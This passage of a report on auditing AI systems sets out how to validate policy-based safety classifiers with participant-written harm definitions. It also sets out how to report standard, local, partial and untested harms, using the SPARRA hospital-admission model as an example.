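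The wording of the policy strongly affects results. In *PolicyGuard* (2026), a classifier meant to stop AI coding assistants from leaking confidential information was right 96.8% of the time with a full written policy and 64.6% with a one-line instruction. Irrelevant text as long as the policy did no better than the one-line instruction (61.4%), so the improvement came from the policy's content. Majumdar and colleagues also found that detailed rules improved results on Bluesky posts, roughly halving the number of posts that models flagged.

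A model could help draft the policy, but people should probably finish it. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026), machine-drafted policies raised the average F1 from 0.68 with no policy to 0.75, but policies written by people gave the best results overall. Participants also have a better idea than a model does of what they meant by the harm.

An auditor could put this into practice as follows:

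1. Write the definition with participants, including exceptions and borderline examples.
2. Ask participants to label a sample of the system's real answers without seeing the classifier's verdicts.
3. Use half the sample to improve the policy and set the threshold for flagging an answer.
4. Measure precision and recall on the other half.
5. Change the policy so that some answers should get the opposite verdict, and check that the classifier's verdicts change too.
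6. Run the classifier on all the answers and correct the total for its known errors.

Ovalle and colleagues also recommend using a labelled sample of one's own conversations to set thresholds. The fifth step is based on *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026), which keeps an image the same and changes the policy. If the verdict stays the same when it should change, the classifier may be relying on a general idea of harm instead of the local definition.

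For the sixth step, suppose the classifier flags 100 of 1,000 answers, with a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67. About 55 of the flags are correct, and these are about 67% of all the harmful answers, so the true total is about 82 (55 ÷ 0.67). This estimate is reliable only if the labelled sample resembles the rest of the answers.

It is also safer to test one harm at a time. When OpenAI gave its models several policies at once and required a correct verdict on every one, the larger gpt-oss-safeguard model succeeded only 46.3% of the time. A model can score this low even if it makes few errors on each policy, because the errors add up. If it were right 93% of the time on each of ten unrelated policies, it would get all ten right only 48% of the time. An auditor who ran separate checks could still see which local definitions were leading to wrong verdicts.

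Some classifiers can output an explanation with each verdict, which helps participants challenge it. But Singh and colleagues found that producing an explanation did not consistently improve accuracy, and OpenAI warns that its models' reasoning can include invented content that does not reflect the policy. Participants should therefore judge the flagged answer itself and use the explanation only as a guide.

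People will not always agree either. In Majumdar and colleagues' study, two of the researchers judged which verdict was better when two models disagreed, and the researchers' agreement was only fair (a kappa of 0.27). If participants disagree this much about a local harm, the auditor should ask them to clarify the definition before blaming the classifier.

### Reporting standard and local results

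A regulator may want to compare SPARRA with another hospital-admission model, while a patient may want to know what happened to the concern they raised. The same report can serve both if it presents the different kinds of result separately.

| Part of the report | What to include | Example for SPARRA |
|---|---|---|
| Standard results | Taxonomy and version, metric, threshold and result | Missed admissions by age group, under "unequal performance across groups" |
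| Local results | Participants' words, metric, their threshold and result | Emergency admissions among patients who scored just below a practice's cut-off |
| Partial tests | What the auditor measured and what is still missing | Missed admissions in deprived areas, as a substitute for patients with low access to resources |
| Untested harms | The reason, the data or method needed, and who could provide it | Late diagnosis among patients on low incomes |

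Standard results are comparable only if auditors use the same metrics, test conditions and thresholds, as well as the same category names. Two auditors could both report on "unequal performance" but reach opposite verdicts on the same model because one used average scores and the other used missed admissions. The study by Thoma and colleagues shows that this could easily happen with SPARRA.

The auditor should report local results beside the standard ones, but not average the two. If nine standard harms had a severity of 1 and one local harm had a severity of 5, the average would be 1.4, which would nearly hide the participants' main concern. If the combined grade used the highest severity instead, organisations would be penalised for consulting patients, because SPARRA would get an E for its local harm while a similar model whose auditors never consulted patients might get an A.

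Keeping the results separate could make the local ones seem less important. To prevent this, the auditor can put both in the opening summary and decide before testing which failures, including at least one local harm, would stop the system from passing. PHAWM's tool already lets participants pass or fail a system against their own criteria, and a report could include those verdicts next to the measured results. Setting thresholds in advance also matters because an organisation that has seen a missed-admission rate of 44% may be tempted to call anything below 50% acceptable.

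Every result should be reported with some indication of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks for typically reporting a single figure without a range. Even a result of zero needs a range, because a model that leaks nothing in 100 trials could still have a true leak rate as high as about 3%.

The list of untested harms may be the easiest part to leave out. Only 34% of the benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed listed the risks they did not cover. Eticas shows such gaps by keeping an empty slot for any mechanism that has no test yet. In its personal data example, the slot is for leaks between customers of the same system, so an E for disclosure doesn't show whether one customer could see another's data.

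Di Campli San Vito and colleagues argue that an audit's feedback should include harms that nobody can measure with the available data. The right response depends on why a harm can't be measured. Public Health Scotland might be able to collect missing data, whereas a harm with no agreed metric needs more work with participants, and a harm that the auditor lacked permission to investigate needs a decision from whoever controls access. If the report names who is responsible for each response, the next auditor can check whether they acted.
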